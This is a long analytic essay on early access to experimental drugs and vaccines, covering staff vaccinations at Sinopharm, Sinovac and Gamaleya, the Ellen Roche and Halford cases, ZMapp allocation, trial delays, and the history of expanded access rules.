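Sinopharm publicized giving its experimental COVID vaccine to its own employees. AP's *Chinese firm reportedly tested vaccine on top execs* describes an online display with the names, titles and photographs of seven employees under the words "Giving a helping hand in forging the sword of victory". An Associated Press story carried by UNB said 30 "special volunteers" were injected before the company had permission for its first human study. Executives reportedly had their injections in March 2020, and the Chinese regulator approved the trial on 12 April, according to collection.news' *Suspicions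 over Sinopharm executives getting COVID shots before clinical trials approved*.

By June, hundreds of Sinopharm's senior managers and employees had taken the company's shots, which were then in Phase 2 trials. Staff at other state-run firms were also offered a vaccine, and many of them would be working abroad, where the virus was still spreading. Fortune (2020) reported that it was unclear how many had accepted or whether anyone would track their reactions.

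Sinovac gave its vaccine to employees later in the testing process and with official permission. The vaccine was in Phase 3 when the company's chief executive, Yin Weidong, told Reuters in September that about 90% of employees and their families had taken it. The company had offered it to roughly 2,000 to 3,000 people under China's emergency-use program (Liu and Munroe, 2020, *90% of China's Sinovac employees, families took coronavirus vaccine, says CEO*). Fortune later put the number at 3,000 employees, plus their families. Yin's wife and parents also took it. He said an outbreak at the company could interrupt vaccine production, which is a better reason than most of the people in the previous cases had.

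Yin also said that doctors had asked about people's health before vaccinating them, that everyone knew the vaccine had completed only early and mid-stage trials, and that the rate of adverse reactions was "very low", though he gave no figure. The data were not part of the registered trial, and he did not expect regulators to rely mainly on them when deciding on approval. By his figures, Sinovac had vaccinated between 1,800 and 2,700 people, with no comparison group.

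In May 2020, Alexander Gintsburg, director of Russia's Gamaleya institute, announced that he and other researchers had injected themselves with the vaccine that became Sputnik V before any human trial. Nobody outside the institute knows how many of its staff took it. In Interfax's *Russian Covid-19 vector vaccine unofficially tested on humans, experiment successful* (2020), he said they did so more to protect themselves and keep working than to test the vaccine, and that they had developed immunity without ill effects. Meduza's *Russia's coronavirus vaccine trials have a few key problems* (2020) judged the staff vaccinations legally doubtful and unsafe. The first official trial, which began in June, was far more careful. Its two groups of 38 volunteers spent two weeks in quarantine before their injections and then stayed isolated in two Moscow hospitals, according to Medical Xpress' *Russia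 starts clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine* (2020).

Gintsburg's explanation had the same flaw as Germán Málaga's in Peru, since no trial had yet shown that the vaccine protected anyone. Staff who felt protected might also have taken more risks with the virus.

In both countries, access soon spread beyond the developers. Kirill Dmitriyev, head of the Russian state fund that paid for the research, said that he and his family had taken the vaccine. By July, while a 100-person Phase 2 trial was still running, Bloomberg had identified dozens of members of the Russian elite who had also taken it. Gintsburg said he knew of no business tycoons among them, and an aide to the health minister said the vaccine had not entered "civilian circulation" (The Moscow Times, 2020). Baraniuk notes that Russia approved the vaccine in August, before Phase 3 had begun.

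China's emergency program covered medical workers, border inspectors, pandemic officials and the military. Sixth Tone's *Experimental COVID-19 Vaccines Given to Hundreds of Thousands of Chinese* (2020) reports that it also included employees of the technology company Huawei, whose claim to priority is less obvious. Vaccination expanded from 30 volunteers inside Sinopharm to hundreds of thousands of people outside it in about six months, before any Phase 3 trial had reported results.

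### Can employees refuse?

All three developers presented their staff as willing, and many probably were, since vaccine scientists had good reason to want a vaccine in the spring of 2020. But Yanzhong Huang, a specialist in Chinese public health, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Global News that when company and government officials take a vaccine, other employees "might feel pressure to participate". Sinovac's 90% uptake is equally consistent with enthusiasm and pressure. The company did not say what happened to the other 10%, which would help distinguish the two.

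The Good Clinical Practice guideline, the international standard for drug trials since 1996, lists "employees of the pharmaceutical industry" as an example of vulnerable subjects. It includes them because of their place in a hierarchy, even though they may be well-paid scientists who understand the drug better than anyone. They may volunteer because they expect some benefit from taking part, or because they fear that a senior colleague will punish them for refusing, even if that colleague has no such intention.

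A researcher who works alone can avoid the problem of coercion. *Severe experimental folate deficiency in a human subject* describes how the author went without folate until anaemia developed. The paper argues that consent rules did not apply, because the experimenter and subject were the same person and no institution was involved that could coerce anyone. This argument is reasonable for a lone experimenter, but it doesn't cover a director who takes a vaccine and then offers it to the staff.

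### The death of Ellen Roche

Ellen Roche was a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins University's asthma and allergy centre in Baltimore. In 2001 she volunteered for a Hopkins study of how deep breaths keep healthy airways open. The researchers had her inhale hexamethonium, which doctors had once prescribed for high blood pressure. Like the vaccine companies, Hopkins was experimenting on its own employee, though it was not developing the drug and had nothing to sell.

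Roche was the third person to inhale hexamethonium. The first had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The lead researcher, Alkis Togias, put this down to a cold and did not promptly report it. The team gave the drug to more people before the symptoms had cleared, and changed the solution and the inhaler during the study without the ethics committee's approval. Roche inhaled the drug in early May and developed a cough. She was in intensive care five days after the dose and died on 2 June.

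The Office for Human Research Protections (2001), the federal agency that oversees government-funded research on people, sent investigators to Hopkins. They found that neither the researchers nor the ethics committee had obtained published reports linking hexamethonium to lung damage, although a routine database search or a recent textbook would have led to them. The chemical was labeled for laboratory use only and not for use as a drug. The consent form described it as a "medication" and did not disclose that inhaling it was experimental or that it could harm the lungs.

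Togias had looked for earlier evidence and found four studies, covering 20 people in all. If a drug harms one person in 20, there is a 36% chance that a group of 20 will include no one it harms. One of the studies had also left out two volunteers' adverse reactions because its researchers did not think the drug had caused them. Researchers had therefore dismissed a warning sign on at least two occasions.

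On 19 July the agency suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Hopkins. PBS's *Research Halt* reported that this affected 2,400 experiments with 15,000 participants. Most studies could resume three days later under strict conditions, according to Bren (2001), but the riskier ones had to wait for a proper review. Hopkins accepted full responsibility for the death but called the suspension unwarranted, pointing out that tens of thousands of people had taken part in its research and only Roche had died. That is a weak defence for an institution whose ethics committees did not discuss most new studies at a full meeting. A low death count is also poor evidence of how often people had come close to serious harm, since the first volunteer's reaction did not reach the committee in time to protect the third.

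The agency's eleven-page letter does not suggest that anyone pressed Roche to volunteer. A doctor phoned her because she was on a register of past study participants. Still, her death led Hopkins to appoint a committee on employees and students as research subjects. Michael McCloskey, one of its members, gave the example of an employee who agrees to join a supervisor's study for fear of losing the job. *Knapp appoints committee to investigate research ethics* (Gitlin, 2002) reports that the committee also worried about students who took part for extra credit. McCloskey wanted them to have a real alternative requiring the same amount of work.

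Better protection against pressure probably would not have saved Roche. An outsider who volunteered freely would have read the same misleading form and inhaled the same chemical. Her case is stronger evidence for independent review than for keeping employees out of trials.

### William Halford's herpes vaccine

William Halford, a microbiologist at Southern Illinois University, was developing a herpes vaccine from a live, weakened form of the virus when he learned in 2011 that he had a rare nasal cancer. He reasoned that he would probably die before the vaccine could reach human trials by the normal route, so he injected himself more than two dozen times and also injected three members of his family. According to KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched 'Rogue' Trial*, he believed this showed that the vaccine was safe.

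Halford did not have herpes, so his injections could not show how the vaccine would affect people who did. He pointed out that he had no complications even though chemotherapy had suppressed his immune system. That is some evidence that the weakened virus would not spread uncontrollably in a frail person, but a suppressed immune system might also fail to produce the strong reactions that a healthier one would.

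Halford then moved on to patients. In 2013 he injected at least eight people in two hotels near his laboratory, according to KFF Health News' *Years Before Heading Offshore, Herpes Researcher Experimented On People In U.S*. He was not a physician, obtained no written consent, and told one participant that publicity about his methods would be "suicide". He also varied the doses, once raising them thirty- to fortyfold within about a month. A Texas man with the facial type of herpes reported a burning rash and a blister, and feared that the vaccine had given him the genital type as well. Experts who reviewed his case thought this was possible. Halford replied that he had not expected that the vaccine strain could reactivate and that he might have to reconsider.

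Instead Halford founded a company, Rational Vaccines, with the filmmaker Agustín Fernández, who had also let Halford inject him. In 2016 they flew 20 American and British patients to the Caribbean island of St. Kitts for three injections each, given in a house. No ethics committee had reviewed the plan. The consent forms stated that Halford was flouting FDA regulations, so these patients knew more than Roche had.

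A web developer said that Halford dismissed his exhaustion and ringing ears as a common cold, just as Togias had explained away the first reaction at Hopkins. A woman from Colorado reported tingling, numbness and a 30-day outbreak. Halford suggested that she had a mosquito-borne virus and later removed her from the trial. Both said that he then stopped sending them questionnaires, although he had promised to follow participants for a year. The company later announced "stunning reductions in herpes symptoms" among the 17 patients who finished. People who felt harmed were more likely to leave early, so counting only those who finished made the vaccine look better than it was.

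Rational Vaccines defended the trial in a statement (Rational Vaccines, 2017), saying that participants had received the protocol, a consent form and clear procedures for reporting adverse events beforehand. Some patients remain grateful. Richard Mancuso told the Illinois Times that his outbreaks had fallen from 25–30 a year to three or four. The vaccine may have helped him, but nobody can tell without a comparison group, and a journal reviewer who saw Halford's manuscript concluded that it had shown "neither safety nor efficacy".

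Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, told KFF Health News that working without oversight might be legal, "but it's wrong". Halford died in 2017, shortly before reporters exposed the trial. The FDA opened a criminal investigation, but it had led to no charges when the Illinois Times reported on the case about five years after his death. In September 2022 federal officials told the university it would face no sanctions. Three recipients had sued the company, and an expert witness for them described continuing pain, fatigue and cognitive difficulty. The company disputes their claims.

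Ralph Steinman, an immunologist at Rockefeller University in New York, learned he had pancreatic cancer in 2007 and sought experimental treatments from his own field. His colleagues prepared vaccines using dendritic cells, the immune cells he had discovered, and got formal permission before treating him. He lived for more than four years, unusually long with that disease, and died in 2011, three days before his Nobel Prize was announced. Nobody can tell whether the vaccines extended his life. But the permission process gave someone other than Steinman and his friends the chance to refuse the treatment, and he did not need to receive it in secret.

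### Does going first show that a product is safe?

Trying a medicine first does show that its developer is sincere. A scientist who knew that a vaccine was dangerous would hardly give it to his own children, so Salk's injections of his children were good evidence that he wasn't lying. They were much weaker evidence that he was right, since Halford was apparently sincere too.

Part of the difficulty is that a small group can miss even common reactions. If *n* people take a drug, the highest true rate of serious reactions that would still produce none 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. That rate is 45% for the five Salks and about one in ten for Sinopharm's 30 volunteers. If 2,700 people at Sinovac had all stayed well, it would be about one in 900, which is respectable, but only if somebody would have noticed and recorded every reaction.

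Self-experiments are much better at showing that something can happen than at showing that a medicine is safe. Barry Marshall swallowed the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, developed gastritis and later shared a Nobel Prize for work on its role in ulcers. *Self-censorship*, a paper on whether journals should publish such experiments, credits that work with saving perhaps millions of lives. Marshall's illness was enough to support his point, but one person staying healthy after taking a medicine proves very little about its safety.

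By inference, the same limit applies when an AI lab points to months of trouble-free use by its own staff. Staff know the system's quirks and may ask it for different things than outsiders would. If nobody was reviewing the records, the lack of reported trouble means little.

The product may also change after the developer has tried it. In 1955, two years after the Salks had their injections, faulty batches of Salk's vaccine killed 11 people and paralysed hundreds. The likely cause, according to History of Vaccines' *Jonas Salk, MD*, was that production methods departed from Salk's instructions and failed to kill all the virus. The family's vaccine had come from Salk's own laboratory, so their good health could not have revealed a fault in another manufacturer's production.

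Testing a medicine on themselves can also make developers too quick to try it on others. Daniel Zagury, a French scientist, felt he could not give his experimental AIDS vaccine to anyone before trying it himself, since it might damage the immune system or even cause the disease. Such damage could take years to appear, but according to the Daily Herald, he gave the vaccine to a small group of children in Zaire soon after injecting himself.

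## What harm did early access do, and to whom?

Early access can harm the person who takes the drug, other patients who needed it, the research that would show whether it works, and the public's trust in medicine. These harms often occur separately. William Halford's herpes vaccine may have injured people he injected, but nobody else was waiting for those doses. When a scarce drug works, early access helps the recipient but harms whoever would otherwise have received it.

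### Injuries to patients

In November 2014 the FDA partly halted trials of aldoxorubicin, a cancer drug made by the California company CytRx, after a patient who had received it under expanded access died. *Company's Compassion Leads to Clinical Hold on Experimental Drug* (Gaffney, 2014) reports that the patient had advanced cancer and had not qualified for any of the company's trials. CytRx had to stop enrolling new patients and added a blood test before each dose in all its studies. The test may have protected later participants, but CytRx added it only because someone had reported the death.

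Manufacturers worry about this kind of outcome. *Investigational New Drugs* (2017), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, says some manufacturers feared that a bad reaction in a very sick patient might delay their drug, and that this could influence whether they gave access. But such delays are rare. Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the FDA reviewed more than 10,000 expanded access requests from 2005 to 2014, involving 1,033 commercial development programs. The agency put two of those programs (0.2%) on hold because of reactions in expanded access patients, whereas about 8% of commercial programs went on hold for any reason. According to slides published by the National Academies, the FDA lifted one of the two holds months later, and the other was a partial hold covering only a specific population.

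The review is good evidence that expanded access seldom disrupts a drug's development, but much weaker evidence that it seldom harms patients, because it counted halted programs rather than injured people. FDA acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether the drug caused a reaction in these patients. They may be sicker than trial participants, have several diseases and take other treatments, and there is usually no comparison group. If a cancer patient's liver fails, the cancer or another medicine could be responsible.

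Nobody knows how often early access injures people, because there are often no records to review. Raus (2016) notes in *An analysis of common ethical justifications for compassionate use programs* that doctors in many programs have no duty to report side effects, although US rules do require it. *Characterizing expanded access and compassionate use programs for experimental drugs* examined 398 programs on the main US trial registry and found that only 2% had reported results there.

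A patient's chance of getting a useful drug depends heavily on timing. The same study found that the FDA had approved 76% of the drugs in registered programs. For drugs that doctors requested for single patients, the figure was about 30%, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. This may be partly because companies tend to open organised programs late. *Equity and capacity to benefit from early access to medicines schemes* (Edwards, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most were in place within 6 to 12 months of approval.

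### The people passed over

Sheik Umar Khan was Sierra Leone's only expert on haemorrhagic fevers and led its fight against Ebola in 2014. He caught the disease that July. There were a few doses of ZMapp in the country. The drug was a mixture of three antibodies that researchers had tested on animals but never on people. His doctors, from Doctors Without Borders and the World Health Organization, debated through the night and decided against using it.

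Khan's doctors had several reasons for not giving him ZMapp. Hundreds of other patients could not have the drug, and the doctors were uneasy about favouring one man. Frightened residents had already attacked health workers, and might do worse if they believed foreigners had killed a national hero (Fofana and Flynn, 2014, *Sierra Leone 'hero' doctor's death exposes slow Ebola response*). Khan was also starting to make his own antibodies, and his doctors expected to transfer him to a European hospital that could handle complications better. According to Fox News, they never told him about ZMapp because they thought it unethical to mention a treatment they might not give. Khan probably understood the risks better than anyone else in the country. His condition then worsened, the evacuation company refused to move him, and he died on 29 July.

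The unused doses went to Liberia. Lance Plyler, a missionary doctor there, had enough of the drug for one person, but two of his American colleagues, Kent Brantly and Nancy Writebol, had Ebola (KFF Health News' *Ebola Doctor Makes Tough Choice To Save The Lives Of Two Colleagues* (2014)). Both received ZMapp, flew to Atlanta for further care and recovered. A Spanish priest who received it died. The last doses went to three African health workers in Liberia. Khan's elder brother told Reuters that a drug good enough for Americans "should have been good enough for my brother".

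The Americans did not take Khan's doses, since his doctors had already decided not to use them. But he had at least as strong a claim to treatment as they did. *Ebola, epidemics, and ethics* argues that health workers should come first because they knowingly risk their lives for others and because keeping them alive helps everyone else. The paper applies this to African workers as much as to Americans and Europeans. By that standard, Khan was a nearly ideal candidate. Daniel Bausch, an American doctor who had urged his colleagues to treat Khan, later said that one could look back and call the decision a mistake.

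Whether Khan died because of it depends on how well ZMapp works, which two randomised trials later tested. The first began in West Africa in March 2015. Researchers planned to enroll 200 patients but had only 72 when the outbreak ended, according to NEJM Journal Watch. *A randomized, controlled trial of Ebola Virus Disease therapeutics*, by Mulangu, Dodd and colleagues, reports the second trial, which took place in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019. It compared ZMapp with the antiviral remdesivir and two newer antibody treatments.

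| Trial | Deaths within 28 days on ZMapp | Deaths in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| West Africa | 8 of 36 (22%) | Standard care alone: 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Congo | 84 of 169 (49.7%) | MAb114: 61 of 174 (35.1%) |
| Congo, after REGN-EB3 joined the trial | 79 of 154 (51.3%) | REGN-EB3: 52 of 155 (33.5%) |

The West African result looks encouraging, but the trial was so small that the true effect could have been anything from 36 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 7 more. The Congo trial showed that both newer treatments were clearly better than ZMapp, but no group received standard care alone, so it did not show that ZMapp was useless. Death rates among patients given ZMapp differed more between the two trials than death rates differed between treatments within either trial, so the recovery of two Americans in a well-equipped hospital is almost no evidence of whether ZMapp works. *Effects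 of therapies for Ebola virus disease*, which pooled the randomised trials, concluded that it was very uncertain whether ZMapp reduces deaths compared with standard care.

Khan therefore lost a chance of survival, but the size of that chance is unknown. If the West African estimate is right, ZMapp would save about one patient in seven. The same uncertainty applies to the hundreds of patients nobody considered for the drug.

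Privileged access doesn't always take a place from someone else. Raus describes an American millionaire with neuroendocrine cancer who gave considerable funding to a trial at Uppsala University in Sweden in exchange for a place in it. He also avoided random assignment, so he was certain to get the treatment. Other patients may have gained if the trial needed his money to go ahead. Such an arrangement is harder to defend when the supply is fixed. Edwards and colleagues note that even the seemingly neutral rule of "first come, first served" mostly favours knowledgeable, well-connected patients.

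### Slower answers

Access to a drug outside a trial can also slow research. Suppose a trial needs 1,000 people, 200 patients become eligible each month, and half of those who can't get the drug elsewhere enroll. The trial gains 100 people a month and fills in 10 months. If 80% of eligible patients get the drug elsewhere, only 40 a month remain, 20 of them enroll, and enrollment takes 50 months.

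If a share *a* of eligible patients gets the drug elsewhere, this trial takes 10/(1 − *a*) months, which is about 11 months at 10%, 20 at 50%, and 100 at 90%. A few presidents and billionaires therefore hardly slow a trial by taking the drug themselves, but the delay becomes serious when a large share of patients does the same.

Early access gets the drug to more people while the trial is delayed, but it may not increase the total who get it over time. Suppose that the drug works, that half the trial's participants receive it, and that every eligible patient can have it as soon as the trial fills and reports. Without outside access, 500 people get it in the trial and another 8,000 over the next 40 months. With 80% outside access, 500 get it in the trial and 8,000 outside it over 50 months. The total after 50 months is 8,500 in both cases, and it would be the same for any share of outside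 access. Early access gives the drug to more of the patients who fall ill early and fewer of those who fall ill later. If the drug turns out to be useless or harmful, 500 people have taken it without outside access, compared with 8,500 with 80% outside access.

The example leaves out the time researchers need to follow up patients and regulators need to review results. Patients who fall ill during that time do better with access outside the trial if the drug works, but most experimental drugs do not.

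#### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

Something similar happened in the United States in the 1990s. Doctors took bone marrow or stem cells from women with breast cancer, gave them enough chemotherapy to destroy their remaining marrow, and then returned the cells. The procedure already worked for some blood cancers, and doctors used it for breast cancer on the theory that more chemotherapy would kill more of the tumour. Patients did not need special status to get it, but they often needed an insurer to pay, and some went to court over coverage.

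One patient was a friend of the patient advocate Musa Mayer. Her first transplant had failed, and her insurer refused to pay for a second, calling it experimental. A judge who had survived cancer himself ruled for her. Six months later she died of damage from the treatment, not of her cancer. According to Mayer's *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised* (2005), more than 20,000 American women had the procedure by the end of the decade.

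As many as five in 100 patients died from the treatment, according to Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation*. If that rate held for all 20,000 women who had the treatment, it killed about 1,000 of them. Meanwhile, hospitals advertised cut-price offers, and one hospital company made $128 million in 1998, largely from cancer centres that performed transplants.

Researchers had expected to enroll about 1,000 women in two randomised trials within three years, but it took seven. If outside access were the only cause of the delay, the formula above would imply that about 57% of eligible women were getting transplants elsewhere. In the meantime, doctors showed patients impressive results from a small randomised trial that later proved to be fraudulent.

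By 2004 a review of the trials had found no convincing evidence that the procedure was useful as a general treatment for breast cancer. *High-Dose Chemotherapy Followed by Autologous Stem Cell Transplantation* cites a pooled analysis of 13 trials with 5,064 women, in which transplant patients went longer without a relapse or other setback. These patients had risked their lives in the hope of living longer, but the analysis found no improvement in overall survival.

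#### Convalescent plasma

In April 2020 the Mayo Clinic began a national expanded access program for convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of blood from people who had recovered from COVID-19. By the end of August it had treated more than 90,000 hospital patients. The program showed that serious transfusion reactions were uncommon, but it could not show whether plasma saved lives, because every patient received it.

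Among about 3,000 patients, 22% of those who happened to get plasma with many antibodies died within 30 days, compared with 30% of those whose plasma had few. This was a reasonable clue, but the patients differed in other ways and there was no untreated group.

RECOVERY, a large British trial run in well over a hundred hospitals, answered the question. It randomly assigned 11,558 hospital patients to plasma or usual care between May 2020 and January 2021, and 24% died in each group. A trial of that size would have needed only about one in eight of the American program's patients. A smaller American trial later found that plasma with many antibodies helped people who received it early, before they were in hospital. About 3% of them were admitted, compared with 6% of those given ordinary plasma. The program had mostly given plasma to people already too ill to benefit.

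Expanded access was only one reason the American answer came slowly. Outbreaks also moved from city to city, and many hospitals had no trial to offer. Britain had a trial ready early, and its chief medical officers urged doctors to enroll patients in it and not to give unproven treatments outside it. Early access interferes much less with gathering evidence when patients can easily join a trial.

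#### Regeneron's antibodies

RECOVERY also tested the antibody mixture that Trump took, starting two weeks before his infusion. Among all 9,785 patients in this comparison, 20% died with the antibodies and 21% without them, a difference that chance could easily explain. But among the patients who had not yet made antibodies of their own, about a third of the total, 24% died with the treatment and 30% without it. Those who already had antibodies did not benefit.

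Recoveries like Trump's could not have revealed this, no matter how many there were. Regeneron's chief executive acknowledged that it was "impossible to know with one patient" whether the drug had helped Trump, Roll Call reported. Doctors would have wasted most of a scarce supply by giving the drug to everyone, and they might have given up on it if they had looked only at the overall result.

### Patients who could not have joined a trial

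However, many patients who get early access would not have entered a trial anyway. Some live too far away, and others are too sick. Raus cites research in which poor physical condition excluded 20 to 35% of potential participants from early trials. Abigail Burroughs, an American student with head and neck cancer, could not join a trial of the drug she wanted because the trial was only for people with colon cancer. Bunnik and colleagues think the usual rule, which limits expanded access to patients who cannot join a trial, addresses the problem.

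They are right about enrollment. In the invented example, if another 100 ineligible patients a month all get the drug, the trial still fills in 10 months. The reply holds when the patient cannot join and there is enough of the drug for the trial as well, but not when patients could enroll and prefer to be certain of getting the drug. Frederick Baron was too sick for Biogen's trial, so treating him took no participant from it. Many of the women who had marrow transplants could have joined a trial, and so could some American plasma patients, if their hospitals had offered one.

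Patients who are ineligible for a trial can still add to the evidence if somebody records what happens to them. For dinutuximab, a childhood cancer drug, the FDA considered safety data from both a randomised trial of 226 patients and an expanded access study of 793. *Generating Evidence from Expanded Access Use of Rare Disease Medicines* counts more than 1,300 published expanded access studies from 2000 to 2022, including one of 4,543 people who took the kidney cancer drug sunitinib. Such studies can reveal rare side effects, but they are poor at showing whether a drug works. GAO found that the FDA used expanded access safety data in only a few approval decisions because the treatment lacks a trial's controls.

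Refusing all access outside trials can also damage evidence. Raus quotes the bioethicist Udo Schuklenk, who wrote that AIDS patients "lied and cheated to get into trials" and dropped out in such numbers that they threatened the whole system. Participants who enroll only to get the drug have good reason to leave if they suspect they are taking a placebo. A separate route for people who cannot join a trial may therefore make the trial more reliable, as long as those who are able to join cannot use that route.

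### Public trust

Damage to trust is the hardest of these harms to measure. After Trump's treatment, Kenneth Kaitin, who headed a centre for drug development research at Tufts University, expected people to ask why they should enroll in a trial and risk getting a placebo. Vinay Prasad, a professor of medicine in San Francisco, worried about the impression that "we save drugs for the important people while average people do clinical trials". These predictions, made within days of the event, were plausible, but Trump's example did not stop RECOVERY, a well-organised trial in another country, from enrolling thousands of people to test the same drug.

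The plasma program did more obvious damage through what officials said about it. When the FDA authorised emergency use of plasma in August 2020, its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said it would have saved 35 of every 100 COVID-19 patients. He had confused a relative difference between groups of treated patients with an absolute reduction in deaths, and he soon conceded that his critics were right. The error came shortly before the agency had to persuade the public to trust its judgement of the first COVID-19 vaccines.

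Distrust was dangerous in Sierra Leone. Fofana and Flynn report that a crowd enraged by a rumour of cannibalism attacked the Kenema clinic, and that several patients fled and spread the infection. Khan's doctors had good reason to fear the consequences if he died after an experimental injection. But withholding the drug also damaged trust in them once two Americans had taken it and lived. Another of Khan's brothers told the New York Times, in a report quoted by Metsch, that the decision looked "a little political". The doctors might have reduced both risks by asking Khan whether he wanted the drug, since his own choice would have been easier to defend to his family and the country than one they made without telling him.

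## What rules did medicine adopt, and how well do they work?

Sheik Umar Khan's doctors had no agreed rule for sharing out a scarce, untested drug. Governments, universities and companies have written many rules on early access over the past century, usually after a shortage, a scandal or a public campaign.

### Rationing insulin and penicillin

In 1922 the Toronto researchers decided to patent their method of making insulin so that nobody else could patent it. They transferred the rights to the University of Toronto for one dollar and told its president that nobody should be able to secure "a profitable monopoly", according to the university's *The Manufacture of Insulin*. The university's Insulin Committee licensed manufacturers and, according to the university's *A Relentless Pace*, controlled when each new supplier could start distributing.

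An advisory committee handled the university's own distribution. Its members included Banting, two of his fellow researchers and the acting director of the laboratory that made insulin in Toronto, so the people distributing the insulin were also producing it. One of the committee's early meetings was on 17 August 1922, the day after Banting examined Elizabeth Hughes. The worst of the shortage was already over by then.

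Individual doctors still chose the patients. According to University of Toronto Libraries, a select group of leading American clinicians began giving insulin to a few of their neediest patients that August, so having a prominent doctor helped. Larger production probably did more for fairness than either committee, and by the end of 1923 insulin was available across North America.

Penicillin rationing was stricter because officials decided which diseases qualified. The Boston physician Chester Keefer later became chairman of the committee that had released Anne Miller's penicillin. During 1942 and the first half of 1943, only 22 specialists received the drug for testing. They could use it for staphylococcal infections and for certain others that sulfa drugs had failed to cure, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Penicillin and the American Public*. From July 1943, the War Production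 Board assigned the whole supply to the armed forces, the Public Health Service and research. Civilians could get only some of the research share.

Many wrote to the White House instead. A woman in Baltimore told President Roosevelt that she had given "Uncle Sam two sons" and asked him to save her husband. Marie Barker, a 19-year-old from Chicago engaged to a soldier, appealed to Eleanor Roosevelt. Keefer's committee refused her because the infection had reached her heart and there was no clinical evidence that penicillin would help, and she died. The committee applied its rule regardless of whom she had written to. But doctors soon learned that larger doses could cure many heart infections, so a rule based on medical criteria can be impartial and still turn away someone the drug might have saved.

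A baby named Patricia had better luck. Her father phoned the city editor of the *New York Journal-American*, who persuaded an official of the War Production Board to release some penicillin. Four hours later a newspaper car with a police escort reached the hospital, according to Time's *Rush on Penicillin* (1943). Patricia had a staphylococcal infection, which was on the committee's list, so the editor may have sped up her treatment rather than won her an exception. The story set off a rush of requests, but only a few applicants got the drug.

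Keefer thought that such stories increased demand and threatened his committee's credibility. A. N. Richards, who had refused to release Miller's dose himself, thought it cruel to raise hopes when the army needed nearly everything. They restricted what the public could learn, which left most doctors as poorly informed as their patients. This must have helped people who already knew a specialist. Rationing ended when production caught up, and penicillin went on ordinary sale in March 1945.

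### From telephone calls to the parallel track

Investigational drugs had no such system. Under the regulations that followed a 1938 US law, a developer could supply one to practically any doctor who signed a promise to use it only for research. The FDA tightened the rules after reports in 1962 that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, but said a developer could still add a doctor to a study by telephone if necessary to save a life.

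That exception became the system for the next two decades, according to *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS* (Nichols, 1991). A doctor called the FDA, and an official decided whether to allow the treatment. Approval required a willing manufacturer, a willing doctor, a consenting patient and some reason to think the treatment was not an outright fraud or poison. The process was quick, but it only worked for patients whose doctors knew which drugs were in testing, and those doctors tended to be at academic hospitals. Some useless or toxic drugs also reached many people who were not very ill.

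AIDS made this approach unworkable because thousands of patients wanted the same few drugs, and FDA officials were reluctant to approve potentially toxic ones after a brief phone call. When the AZT trial ended early, in September 1986, 19 of the 137 patients taking a placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 taking the drug. Within a week of receiving these results, the agency authorised treatment outside the trial, and more than 4,000 people got AZT before its approval in March 1987, according to FDA (1995).

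Two months later the FDA wrote this kind of access into regulations. A patient had to have a serious or life-threatening illness and no satisfactory alternative. The developer had to have evidence that the drug was relatively safe and "may be effective". It also had to be running controlled trials or have finished them, and be seeking approval diligently.

These rules drew opposite complaints. Charles Moertel, a cancer researcher at the Mayo Clinic, called them "a totally irresponsible regulatory act" (Marwick, *FDA Issues Final Rules on Fast Track Drugs*). He was criticizing a version the FDA had already revised to calm scientists' fears about safety and trials. People with AIDS thought the agency interpreted "may be effective" so strictly that patients got drugs only between the end of testing and approval.

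The record supports the patients. FDA's *HIV/AIDS Treatment INDs Allowed to Proceed* lists eleven AIDS-related products that patients received under the 1987 rules, and the agency later approved all of them. Since most drugs that enter human testing fail, this suggests that the FDA waited until it was nearly sure a drug worked before allowing early access. The wait protected patients from bad drugs, but it did little for those who could not live that long.

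ACT UP, the best-known AIDS protest group, wanted a say in the decisions as well as faster access. In *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, it demanded full voting members on every decision-making body in the federal AIDS program, including ethics committees. By 1990, people with AIDS sat on government advisory committees, and a new program had begun running trials through community clinics and private practices, reaching patients whom university hospitals had missed.

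In June 1989 Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's infectious disease institute, proposed a "parallel track". Patients could get a promising drug on weaker evidence than the 1987 rules required, but only if they could not join a trial because they did not meet the entry criteria, were too sick or would suffer undue hardship, such as a long journey to a research centre. The developer had to show that it could make enough of the drug for patients both inside and outside the trials. Phase 2 trials had to start enrolling by the time the wider release began, and someone had to monitor whether that release drew patients away from them, as happened with bone marrow transplants in the 1990s. The proposal also called for one national ethics panel, because review by hundreds of local committees would have taken too long.

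The antiviral ddI was already going to patients on similar terms. More than 21,000 people received it outside trials between 1989 and 1991. In March 1990, newspapers reported that patients outside the trials were dying at a much higher rate than trial participants. A Harvard researcher called the death rate "an absolute disgrace". The FDA, the manufacturer and patient advocates replied that these patients had been sicker from the start. That probably explained much of the difference, but nobody could tell how much without a comparison group.

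The government formally adopted the parallel track in April 1992, but developers hardly used it. FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval of New Therapies Related to HIV/AIDS* says that stavudine was the only drug ever submitted, and that about 12,000 people received it that way. It lists 11 AIDS drugs with about 83,000 early enrolments in total, so stavudine accounted for roughly 15% of them. Other forms of early access already existed, and faster approval meant patients had less need of a special program. The FDA had taken six months to review ddI but took six weeks to review indinavir in 1996.

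The stavudine program is also good evidence on fairness, because it had published rules and plenty of places. Anderson, Dunkle and colleagues counted 8,127 patients by July 1993 and found that white men from large cities on the two coasts were overrepresented. This could have arisen without any official favouring them, since they were presumably more likely to have a doctor who knew about the program and could handle the paperwork.

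### Expanded access today

The FDA rewrote its rules in 2009. It acknowledged in *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2009) that this was partly because a patient's chances of getting an experimental drug still depended on the "relative sophistication" of the place where they were treated. The agency hoped that detailed criteria would make more people aware of expanded access. The regulations now cover single patients, intermediate-sized groups and large programs. The FDA last revised its guidance on them in April 2026.

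All three kinds of access have to meet the same general conditions, which LegalFix's *Requirements for all expanded access uses* reproduces in part:

- **Need.** The disease is serious or immediately life-threatening, and no comparable or satisfactory treatment exists.
- **Balance of risk.** The potential benefit justifies the potential risks.
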